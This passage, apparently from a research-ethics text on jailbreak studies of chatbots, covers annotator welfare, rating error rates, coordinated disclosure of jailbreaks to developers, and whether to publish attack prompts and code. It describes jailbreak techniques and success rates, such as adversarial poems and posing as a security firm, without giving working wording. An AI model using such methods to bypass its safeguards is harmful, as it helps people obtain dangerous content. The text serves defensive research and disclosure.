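Consent should come first and be specific. Zhang and colleagues' participants wanted warnings about the activities, the content and its possible effects. "Some material may be offensive" gives an annotator very little information. The hypothetical team should say how many hours of hate speech and self-harm material to expect, and show a few mild examples before anyone decides whether to take part. It should separately tell red-teamers that they will have to write as an abuser would. A warning may not make the reading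 less distressing, but people need it to know whether to decline.

People should be able to skip an item or leave the study. Skipping protects annotators but makes the results somewhat less accurate, because they will probably skip the worst outputs. Suppose the team selects 2,400 outputs and annotators skip 60. If they mark 20% of the other 2,340 as harmful, the true figure for all 2,400 could be anywhere from 19.5% to 22%. The team can report that range or ask a senior researcher to rate the 60, but it should not press the annotators to go back to them.

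The evidence for caps on daily exposure is mixed. In the AURA survey, people who worked for longer without a break slept worse. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators from countries including India and the Philippines and found that hours of distressing content per day did not predict PTSD or depression. But most of these moderators saw such content for about four hours a day or less, possibly because their employers already had caps. The study therefore could not show the effects of longer daily exposure. A limit of two hours a day, in two sessions, is a cautious guess. A paper that reports using a limit should say what it was.

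Blurring has some support from workers who use it. Zhang and colleagues found that people who worked longer without a break rated image blurring as more useful. But one worker needed images in black and white, and another wanted them unfiltered to understand the context. For text, the team can show the category of each output first and hide the output itself until the annotator clicks on it. This prevents surprises, but the annotator still has to read the text to rate it.

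Debriefing means talking about the work after a session and again at the end of the study. In Gauthier and colleagues' international group, moderators who had discussed their job with more people had fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression. The pattern was not clear in the smaller US group, and the link may exist because people who feel well talk more. Still, a confidentiality agreement should let annotators discuss what the work is like with friends, family or a doctor, as long as they don't repeat a working attack. Red-teamers may need a different debriefing from annotators, one that covers the defensive purpose of the requests they wrote and what the team learned from them.

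Many workers who use counselling like it. All 67 people in the AURA survey had access to professional support, and the average rating was 3.9 out of 5. However, only 48 had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. One worker called the sessions a waste because they excluded problems from outside work. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who treat unused counselling as proof that nobody needed it, since workers may fear for their jobs or feel ashamed to ask. The counsellor should therefore be independent of the team and not report who attends.

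A list of phone numbers is not enough where there are hardly any mental-health professionals to call. Gonzalez and Matias cite a rate of 0.2 per 100,000 people in Kenya. The team should book and pay for a few sessions in advance, in a language the annotators speak, and keep them available for several months after the study, because distress may continue after the work ends.

Breaks should be paid. People paid by the item lose money whenever they take a break, and OSHwiki warns that workers may get around safeguards to earn more. For annotators who each read for nine hours at $20 an hour, a ten-minute break every hour would cost the team about $180 in total. No trial shows that such breaks prevent harm, but the cost is low enough to justify them without that evidence.

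Researchers need protection too. A doctoral student who debugs the script may read more raw output than any annotator and have no contract that mentions it. Gonzalez and Matias note that engineers and designers also encounter harmful content at work. The caps and counselling should cover everyone on the team, and students should be able to refuse a category of content without giving their thesis supervisor a reason.

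Using prepared requests can also make the attacker's role easier. A red-teamer in the AURA study found it reassuring to run a ready-made list and think, "I didn't come up with this." The hypothetical team could therefore take its most unpleasant requests from an existing collection, if those requests suit the research question.

In hate-speech tests, members of the targeted group may notice coded insults that others miss, but they may also suffer more from reading them. The same red-teamer wanted diverse teams but warned that repeated exposure to offensive material about oneself could have lasting effects. The team can invite and pay members of the group to help define what counts as harmful, without expecting them to rate hundreds of outputs about themselves.

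### How much the annotators need to read

The safeguard that the team controls most directly is the amount of reading. Two ratings for every output would show where annotators disagree, but for all 12,000 outputs this means 24,000 ratings instead of the 14,400 in the team's earlier plan. If each rating takes 40 seconds, the time for each of the six annotators is

12,000 × 2 × 40 / 6 = 160,000 seconds,

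or about 44 hours. A random sample of 2,400 outputs would take each of them about 9 hours. For the reduced study of 6,510 outputs, the figure is about 24 hours.

The sample gives a less precise success rate. If 20% of outputs are harmful, the margin of error rises from about 0.7 percentage points for 12,000 outputs to about 1.6 for 2,400, using the earlier formula with 0.2 × 0.8 in place of 0.5 × 0.5.

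That formula assumes the outputs are independent, but each request produces 20 outputs, and a request that succeeds once is more likely to succeed again. To allow for this, the team can multiply the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of outputs it rates for each request and ρ is the correlation between them. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2 and that the team rates one output from each chatbot for every request, choosing the phrasing at random.

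| | All 12,000 outputs | Sample of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs each annotator reads | 4,000 | 800 |
| Harmful outputs among them | 800 | 160 |
| Hours for each annotator | 44 | 9 |
| Working days at two hours a day | 22 | 4 to 5 |
| Total pay at $20 an hour | $5,300 | $1,100 |
| Margin of error if outputs are independent | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Margin of error with a correlation of 0.2 | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |

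With this correlation, each annotator would have to read for 35 more hours to reduce the margin from 2.0 points to 1.6. Few if any decisions about a chatbot are likely to depend on that difference. The money saved by skipping those hours could pay for the breaks and the counselling.

The sample is less suitable for comparing chatbots or finding rare dangers. It contains only 600 outputs from each chatbot, so the margin of error for a single chatbot is about 3 points, too wide to rank chatbots with similar rates. If six of the 12,000 outputs contain usable weapons instructions, a random sample of 2,400 has about a one-in-four chance of including none of them.

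If the team has no use for the 9,600 outputs outside the sample, it should not generate them. If it needs them, for example to look for rare failures, it can scan them with a program.

### Automated raters

An automated rater, usually a second language model, can rate all 12,000 outputs without anyone having to read them. But it makes errors that the team cannot find unless people check some of its ratings.

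Tan and colleagues compared human labels for 2,869 outputs with the majority vote of several automated raters. Two annotators labelled each output, and a third settled disagreements. For harmful requests, the automated raters missed 18.3% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. For harmless requests about sensitive subjects, they missed 42.2% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 23.4% of the harmless ones. The annotators found 45 harmful outputs among 1,435 answers to those sensitive requests, while the automated raters flagged 352.

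If 2,400 of the 12,000 outputs are harmful and the hypothetical team's automated raters err at the same rates as Tan and colleagues' raters did on harmful requests, they would find 1,961 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flag 960 harmless ones. The team would report a success rate of 24.3% instead of 20%. This error exceeds the margin for the human-rated sample, and rating more outputs automatically would not reduce the error.

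The team can correct the result if it knows how often its raters are wrong:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

In the example this is (0.243 − 0.100) / (1 − 0.100 − 0.183), or 20%. But the team should estimate the error rates from its own human-labelled sample, because Tan and colleagues' figures varied so much by type of request. It should also check each chatbot and phrasing separately, because a rater that is too strict with one chatbot's style could make that chatbot look more dangerous than the others.

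Some teams ask people to read only the outputs that the program flags. This would cut the number they read from 12,000 to 2,921, but the work would be more unpleasant because two-thirds of those outputs would be harmful, compared with one-fifth of a random sample. The annotators would also never see the 439 harmful outputs that the program missed. Gillespie and colleagues worry that automation will make the remaining human workers less visible, so that organisations spend less on protecting them. A team that uses automated raters should track how many harmful outputs each person reads as well as their hours, and should shorten sessions when the program's filtering leaves them with a higher share of harmful material.

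The hypothetical study would probably work best if the six annotators rated the random sample and a program screened the rest. Their ratings give the success rate and show how often the program is wrong. Senior researchers can read the few flagged outputs that might contain dangerous instructions, under the same daily limit as everyone else.

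## Reporting a flaw to the developers

Suppose the annotators' ratings show that one of the team's phrasings gets past the chatbots' safeguards far more often than a plain request does. Only the developers can repair the chatbots, so the team has to tell them how the phrasing works. If the team told everyone at once, people who wanted to misuse the phrasing would learn it too. Software-security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades through coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agree with them on when to make it public.

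### How coordinated disclosure works in software

A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser sends the company a private report that explains how to reproduce it. The company acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and writes a fix. In the meantime, both sides keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. The company then releases the fix, and the researcher publishes an account of the flaw, which gives users a reason to update.

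A flaw in a shared piece of code can affect dozens of companies, and the researcher may not know who they all are. If one company releases its fix early, attackers can work out the flaw from the fix and attack the other companies' customers. A coordinator can find the companies and get them to release their fixes together. The best known, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports since 1988.

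There is some evidence that reporting flaws to developers works. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders improved software security and made companies release fixes much faster. According to the paper, flaw reporting for AI is decades behind, partly because jailbreaks differ from ordinary software flaws.

### Why jailbreaks fit the process badly

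A browser company can often reproduce a flaw by following the researcher's steps once, but a chatbot may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. If a phrasing works 30% of the time, an employee who tries it five times has a 17% chance of seeing only refusals and may close the report. The researcher therefore needs to say how many attempts the team made and how many succeeded. The report also needs the date of the attempts, because a developer can change a chatbot without telling its users, and nobody outside the company can then reproduce the result.

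Some developers require reported attacks to meet a minimum success rate. In its public Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hidden text that hijacks another person's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. That rule would work poorly for jailbreaks, because someone attacking a chatbot directly can try again. At a 30% success rate, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed about two-thirds of the time.

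Fixes for language models are also less complete than fixes for ordinary software. A programmer can often correct the line of code that caused a browser flaw, but a language model has no single line to correct, so the developer retrains the model or adds a filter that catches most attempts. In June 2026 Anthropic added a filter to its model Claude Fable 5 in response to a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic said the answers that still got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker. For a more dangerous jailbreak, 99% might not be enough. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

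One jailbreak can also work on many models built separately by competing companies. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Coordinating the fixes is easier in one respect than it is for browsers, because one developer can usually repair its chatbot immediately without exposing the others. A commercial chatbot runs on its developer's own computers, so attackers cannot take the fix apart to find the flaw, as they can with a browser update.

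### Disputes about severity

Developers and researchers often disagree about how much a jailbreak matters. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After the US government learned of their report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

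Anthropic later tested weaker models and reported that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had helped only with routine defensive work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it was right to make the comparison, because a jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help from a model that doesn't refuse.

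The episode led Anthropic to draft a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In Anthropic's published draft, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four scales.

| Scale | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up even experts | Existing tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
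| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes little effort or skill with language models | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. An assessor can raise the level for a reason the scores don't cover, such as a flaw with no quick fix, but cannot lower it.

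Anthropic illustrates the capability scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

This reasoning suits hacking much better than it suits the harms in the hypothetical study. Anyone can write an insult without help, so a phrasing that produced thousands of threats against one person might score close to zero for capability gain. Advice about self-harm can hurt a person in crisis even if it is no better than what is already online. The framework covers only cyberattacks, and developers would need a different scale for these harms.

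The discoverability scale also gives a jailbreak a lower score if the researcher keeps it secret than if they post it on social media. This reflects the immediate danger accurately, but it could lead developers to put off fixing flaws that discreet researchers report. Developers could avoid this by setting repair deadlines according to the score a jailbreak would have if it became public.

### Where to report a jailbreak in late 2026

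Most AI developers' bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, exclude jailbreaks. The table shows the main channels that accept them at three companies. Its information comes from the companies' own pages, except for the terms of Anthropic's two specialised programs, which come from *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

| Channel | What it accepts | Who can use it | Confidentiality |
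|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a biosafety test, for $50,000 | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Invited researchers | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber program | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks, unpaid | Anyone | No non-disclosure agreement; timing agreed with Anthropic |
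| Anthropic's email address | Any jailbreak | Anyone | Anthropic's general policy asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation |
| Google's product feedback | Harmful content, including jailbreaks | Any user | No agreement to sign |

OpenAI turned its biological bounty into a permanent program in July 2026 and doubled the top reward. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the version opened in April, which challenged researchers to find one prompt that would get answers to five biosafety questions in a new chat. Its non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, output, finding and message. The hypothetical team should keep anything it intends to publish out of such a program.

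OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. A prompt that reliably produces self-harm advice might qualify, but one that only makes the chatbot rude would not.

Anthropic's public bounty policy of 7 May 2026 also excludes jailbreaks, but it asks researchers to report them by email with enough detail to reproduce the problem. The company says it supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities, will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies, and will acknowledge a submission within three business days. It wrote these promises for a program about infrastructure and code, so a researcher should ask whether they also apply to an emailed jailbreak. The policy also sets no deadline for Anthropic to give the written confirmation. Anthropic's separate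 list of reporting channels gives a different email address for jailbreaks, so a careful team would write to both.

Google has excluded jailbreaks from its reward program since at least 2023, when it explained that its AI products already had a separate channel for reporting harmful content (Google, 2023). In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a new reward program for AI flaws, which also excluded jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's stated reason was that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It wants them reported through the feedback buttons in its products instead, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

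Google's position on rewards is reasonable, because a bounty works best when an engineer can confirm a flaw, fix it and pay the finder, which may not be possible with a jailbreak. This is a reason not to pay for each report, but it doesn't explain why researchers should get no reply. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method behind it. They received no acknowledgement and had no way to follow up.

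### Confidentiality and its critics

Rich Barton-Cooper has found several universal jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments. In their August 2026 essay, they argue that researchers have no safe way to report the most dangerous jailbreaks unless they agree to stay silent about them permanently. That claim is too strong for Anthropic, which invites researchers to email it any jailbreak. But they are right that neither company offers an open program with clear terms for reporting weapons jailbreaks.

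Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly to the length and breadth of the non-disclosure agreements. An ordinary embargo lasts a few months and lets a researcher warn other affected companies privately. Under the bounty agreements, a researcher may never be able to publish, and it is unclear whether one who finds that a jailbreak also works on another company's model is allowed to tell that company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these terms protect the developers' reputations more than the public.

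Gleave and Barton-Cooper also object that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished standards. A company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many developers, but he and Barton-Cooper write that developers still dispute the severity of its findings and set repair dates without consulting it.

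Developers receive many worthless reports. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). When Anthropic opened its weapons bounty to new applicants in 2025, it said it was limiting the program to invited researchers so that it could give them timely feedback. Anthropic also offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025), a reward that would attract many applicants.

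Secrecy is also legitimate when the output could help someone build a weapon. But a company can choose whom it admits without controlling what they say years later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a reasonable compromise. The confidentiality agreement would permanently cover harmful outputs and complete prompts, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could warn governments and other affected developers at any time. Developers would publish their grading standards and let an independent expert hear appeals.

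Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks already works much like this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that Anthropic made it more open because the government had just forced the company to withdraw Fable 5, not because cyberattacks are a greater danger than biological weapons. The timing fits, though Anthropic may also regard a leaked biological jailbreak as harder to contain.

### One report for many developers

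Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a standard AI flaw report in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a researcher would identify the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, the researcher would also report how often relevant prompts produce the bad result. A new coordination centre would send each report to everyone who could help, decide how long to withhold sensitive flaws from the public, and handle requests for more time.

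FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, puts part of this proposal into practice. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, as well as several public databases of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They identified five problems and designed a response to each.

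| Problem | What they found | What FLARE-AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find and understand | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels; 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports | Lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each |
| Scope is unclear and categories do not match | Some systems take only security flaws, others only harm that has already happened | Accepts every kind of flaw and sorts them afterwards |
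| Reports lack useful details | Forms have between 7 and 53 fields, yet most collect the model's name without its version or how the user reached it | Requires 6 fields and offers up to about 30 |
| Recipients rarely share reports | There is little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw | Prepares one report for several recipients |
| Some evidence is illegal to possess | Few systems warn reporters about child sexual abuse material | Blocks such reports and directs people to the proper authorities |

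A reporter starts by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already hurt someone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. For example, a jailbreak that has not yet caused harm brings up questions about what an attacker would need. The software then produces a machine-readable report and suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive it. The reporter chooses among them or downloads the report without sending it.

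When CERT/CC receives a report, its staff review it and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the staff can also look for the same weakness in other companies' products, which a single reporter seldom has the time or access to do.

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when Zhu and colleagues released it on 1 July 2026. It could prepare a report for dozens of recipients but deliver it only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive one, so a team that uses it should confirm that each report arrived. Security researchers had tried early versions by filing reports on real flaws, which led to practical improvements such as an "unknown" option. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

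Sending a working jailbreak to more people also makes a leak more likely. FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports, but every recipient has a copy. The hypothetical team should give the jailbreak's phrasing only to developers and CERT/CC. After the embargo ends, it should send public databases a description that leaves out the phrasing.

### Fixed deadlines and flexible embargoes

Under a fixed deadline, the researcher publishes after a set number of days whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long given companies 90 days, and CERT/CC has traditionally allowed 45. The 2024 safe harbor proposal suggested 90 days for AI flaws. The main advantage is that a company cannot bury a report by ignoring it. Researchers also don't have to negotiate with a company that may later employ them or control their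 access to its models.

A fixed disclosure period can be too short for a jailbreak. A developer rushing to meet it may release a crude filter that blocks people asking for help, such as someone with questions about a friend's depression who is stopped by a filter against self-harm advice. The period can also be too long if people are already sharing the prompt online. Withholding it for 90 days then protects nobody, and the researcher should warn the developer the same day.

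The usual argument for a deadline is also weaker here. When a browser company misses its deadline, customers who learn the details can switch off the faulty feature or use another browser until the fix arrives. But people who learn how a jailbreak works cannot repair the chatbot. Knowing that one exists may still help, since a school could choose a different chatbot and a parent could pay closer attention.

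It therefore makes sense to set a deadline for announcing that a flaw exists, and to decide separately when to reveal the method. Ninety days is a reasonable default for the announcement. The researcher could extend the deadline if the developer explains the delay and names a new date. A developer that only says it is "looking into it" should not get an extension, because an embargo with no end date gives the developer the same power as a non-disclosure agreement.

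### When a developer does not answer

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI at the email address the company had given for problems with its models. His report included screenshots of harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to this silence, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence later. An understaffed safety team or a badly monitored inbox would explain it equally well. One researcher's account of one report can't show how often companies ignore jailbreaks, or whether xAI quietly fixed this one.

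A researcher who hears nothing should first assume that the message was missed and try another route, such as the company's security team or an employee the researcher knows. If that fails, the researcher should ask a coordinator to contact the company, which may take the coordinator's message more seriously. The researcher has to choose between staying silent and telling a government or the public only if the coordinator gets no response either.

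Governments can sometimes do things a researcher cannot, such as reach a company's executives, test the jailbreak with experts cleared to see classified information, and, in some countries, order a repair. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks itself. But a government may react strongly. In the Fable 5 case, users around the world lost access for more than two weeks over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. A researcher who contacts officials should therefore include any evidence that the risk is limited, such as weaker models giving the same answers. Officials in some countries might also want to use a jailbreak themselves, so the researcher should think about which government to tell.

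If a model gives accurate weapons instructions and its developer doesn't respond to the report within a few days, the researcher should contact the responsible government body right away. National security officials can do little about hate speech, so a public notice will probably achieve more in that case.

A public notice can name the chatbot, describe the kind of harm and list the dates when the researcher contacted the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay does roughly this for xAI without explaining the jailbreak. The notice may encourage attackers to look for the method, but people already know that chatbots have jailbreaks, so it adds much less risk than publishing the jailbreak's wording would. If the researcher stays silent, customers keep relying on a safeguard the researcher knows is weak, and the company benefits from not answering.

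### A timeline for the hypothetical study

The first developer gave the team permission to test its chatbot, the second admitted the team to a research program, the third never replied and the fourth refused. Suppose one phrasing succeeds for 240 of 600 requests on the first chatbot (40%), 180 of 600 on the second (30%) and 60 of 150 on the third (40%). Plain requests succeed about 5% of the time on the first two chatbots. The team did not try the phrasing on the fourth chatbot, so it does not know whether that chatbot has the flaw.

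The team writes one report listing the phrasing, the success rates, the dates, the model versions and how it accessed each chatbot. The report includes a few mild outputs as evidence and leaves out the dangerous ones, because the developers can generate their own.

| Date in 2027 | What the team does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Sends the report to all four developers and proposes to announce the flaw on 1 June, 90 days later | The first, second and fourth developers reply by 8 March |
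| 10 March | Writes to the third developer's security team and asks colleagues for a personal contact | No reply |
| 17 March | Asks CERT/CC to contact the third developer | CERT/CC gets no reply either |
| 2 April | Retests the first chatbot after a fix, with its developer's permission | 2 of 60 requests succeed |
| 3 May | Considers the second developer's request to wait until 1 July because its new filter blocks harmless questions about mental health | Agrees, since the developer has given a reason and a date |
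| 17 May | Sends the third developer the text of the notice it will publish on 1 June | No reply |
| 28 May | Tries the phrasing on the third chatbot with ten mild requests | Four succeed |
| 1 June | Publishes a notice about the third chatbot without the phrasing | The third developer still does not reply |
| 1 July | Retests the second chatbot with permission and ends the embargo on its results | 1 of 60 requests succeeds |

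The team also reports the flaw to the fourth developer, even though it refused to take part, because its users may face the same danger. The developer can try the phrasing itself and doesn't have to share the result. If it keeps the result private, the team should write that it doesn't know whether the fourth chatbot is affected.

The retests can be small because the team only needs to know whether the fixes made a large difference. Two successes in 60 is about 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 12%, so the team should say the fix greatly reduced the problem, not that it removed the problem. Ten requests are enough for the third chatbot, which the team is testing without permission. If the phrasing still worked 40% of the time, the chance of ten refusals in a row would be less than 1%.

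The team can wait for the second developer without delaying the warning about the third. The notice of 1 June does not mention the second chatbot or describe the method, so it gives attackers little help against either chatbot. The deadline also doesn't require the team to publish the phrasing, which still works on the third chatbot and which its users cannot block.

The team can submit its paper to a conference at any time after 3 March, because USENIX requires researchers to tell the companies before submitting but doesn't require them to wait for fixes. The team should tell the reviewers which embargoes are still running. If the third developer answers in August, the team should send the report again, offer to help test a fix and add the reply to its public notice.

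## Publishing prompts, outputs and code

The hypothetical team has told all four developers about its phrasing, and two have largely fixed their chatbots. The team now has to decide what to publish. It could describe how the attack works, print the exact prompts, release the code that sends them and quote what the chatbots wrote. These four items help different people, so the team should decide on each separately.

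A developer who wants to train a filter needs many prompts but can generate the outputs. A scientist who wants to check a reported success rate needs the outputs and the scoring code. Someone who wants to threaten a former partner needs one working prompt, but sending ten thousand threats also requires code that automates the prompting.

### Release options

The team can publish a prompt, output or piece of code in full, redact the dangerous part, share it only with people whose identity and purpose somebody has checked (gated release), publish it later, or keep it private.

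| | Attack description | Exact prompts | Attack code | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Defenders can prepare for similar attacks; attackers learn what to try | Anyone can repeat the test or misuse the prompt | Scientists can check every step; attackers can automate the attack | Scientists can check the ratings; everyone gets the harmful text |
| Redaction | Readers learn the type of weakness; skilled attackers may fill the gaps | A harmless example shows the form; it may also reveal the pattern | Scientists can check sampling and scoring; attackers must write the rest | Readers see the tone; the remaining text may still contain clues |
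| Gated release | Defenders can study the full method; a recipient may leak it | Vetted scientists can repeat the test; a leak helps everyone else | Vetted scientists can run it; a leak lets attackers automate | Vetted scientists can rate the text again; a leak exposes it |
| Delayed release | Developers get time to respond; other scientists wait | Developers can block the prompts first; they may still work elsewhere | Developers can prepare; attackers get the tool later | Scientists wait; the text is usually just as harmful later |
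| Withholding | Attackers learn only that a flaw exists; scientists cannot assess the method | Attackers must find their own; nobody can repeat the exact test | Attackers must build their own, and so must scientists | Attackers get nothing; readers must trust the ratings |

Gated release is an attractive compromise, but it gets riskier with each person admitted. If every recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five recipients and 40% with 50. Gating can also shut out capable researchers who have no university address. Authors who control access may be tempted to refuse their critics, so the university's data office could decide on requests instead.

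### The case for openness

Scientists want to see prompts and code because a jailbreak result is hard to check without them. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and tested each under conditions close to the original. On average, the success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published figures, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, partly because of details such as how a program handles retries. If a team releases neither prompts nor code, other scientists who get a lower rate cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or their copy of the attack was poor.

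Advocates of openness also point to the failures of secrecy in security. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. In the 1990s, researchers who thought software companies were ignoring private reports began posting details of the flaws on public mailing lists. An attack that any journalist can try is much harder for a company to dismiss than a vague warning.

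Lent and colleagues argue that defenders benefit when friendly researchers share what they find, because criminals and hostile states have an incentive to spend time on a promising flaw while defenders are busy with alerts and incidents. Researchers who study the security of language models also tend to have few resources, and can help each other by releasing code where appropriate.

USENIX adds that attackers may discover a flaw independently, so people remain exposed if a researcher finds it and tells nobody. This is a strong argument for telling the developers, which the hypothetical team has already done, but a weaker one for telling everyone. Kerckhoffs's principle is similarly limited as an argument for publishing. He wanted designers to build systems that, like a good cipher, stay secure when their design is public. Chatbot safeguards do not yet meet that standard, so publishing a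 working jailbreak gives people a way to bypass them.

### The case for restraint

People who favour restraint worry most about flaws that developers have not fixed, because the people at risk cannot repair the chatbot themselves. Withholding a prompt is also easier to undo than publishing it, because a team cannot take back a prompt once others have copied it.

Waiting for a fix is more complicated when an attack works on several companies' models. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tried 20 harmful requests written as poems on 25 models from nine companies. The poems succeeded 62% of the time overall and at least 70% of the time on 15 of the models. If one company fixed its models, people could still use the poems to cause harm with the other companies' models.

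Attackers can also move quickly. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. That figure covers only widely exploited flaws, so it does not show how dangerous a typical disclosure is. It also concerns ordinary software, but a published jailbreak could spread at least as fast because an attacker only has to copy some text.

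Researchers have a strong reason to withhold weapons instructions and the prompts that produce them, because publishing them could lead to severe harm. That risk hardly justifies withholding the code that draws a random sample and calculates a success rate, since this code gives attackers almost no help and sceptical scientists need it to check the results.

### Whether attackers reuse published jailbreaks

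The two sides disagree partly about facts. Withholding details achieves little if attackers never read research papers, or if published jailbreaks stop working within weeks. There is much better evidence on how long jailbreaks keep working than on who uses them.

Fang and colleagues tested their 30 rebuilt attacks, published between October 2023 and December 2025, on ten models. The average success rate was 79% on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 30% on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. An attack's age was a poor predictor of whether it still worked. On GPT-5.1, an attack from October 2024 succeeded 78% of the time, and one from June 2025 never succeeded.

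In *Paper2Skill*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 30 published attacks into reusable packages and ran 4,800 tests on each of three 2026 models. The attacks succeeded 91% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 31% on GPT-5.5 and 11% on Claude Opus 4.8. An AI agent wrote new prompts for each request, so these figures measure the success of the published methods, not of the original prompts.

Old jailbreak prompts can also keep working without changes. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that internet users had shared by 2024. With up to 55 attempts per request, the prompts succeeded for 98% of requests on two commercial models, 54% on GPT-5.4 and 14% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A casual user who tried only one prompt would probably succeed less often.

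Researchers ran all of these tests, using standard sets of harmful requests and automated judges. The tests are good evidence that some published attacks keep working for more than a year, but they cannot show that criminals use those attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had got its model to help them break into computer systems, partly by claiming to work for a security company. Malicious people therefore do jailbreak deployed models, but these hackers did not need published research to think of lying about their employer.

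The evidence that publishing a new jailbreak increases misuse is therefore weak. Developers are best placed to improve it, since they could search their logs for a published prompt and compare its use before and after publication. Until they do, a team should assume that some attackers will read its paper, because the method may stay useful for a long time and reading the paper takes almost no effort.

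### What three teams published

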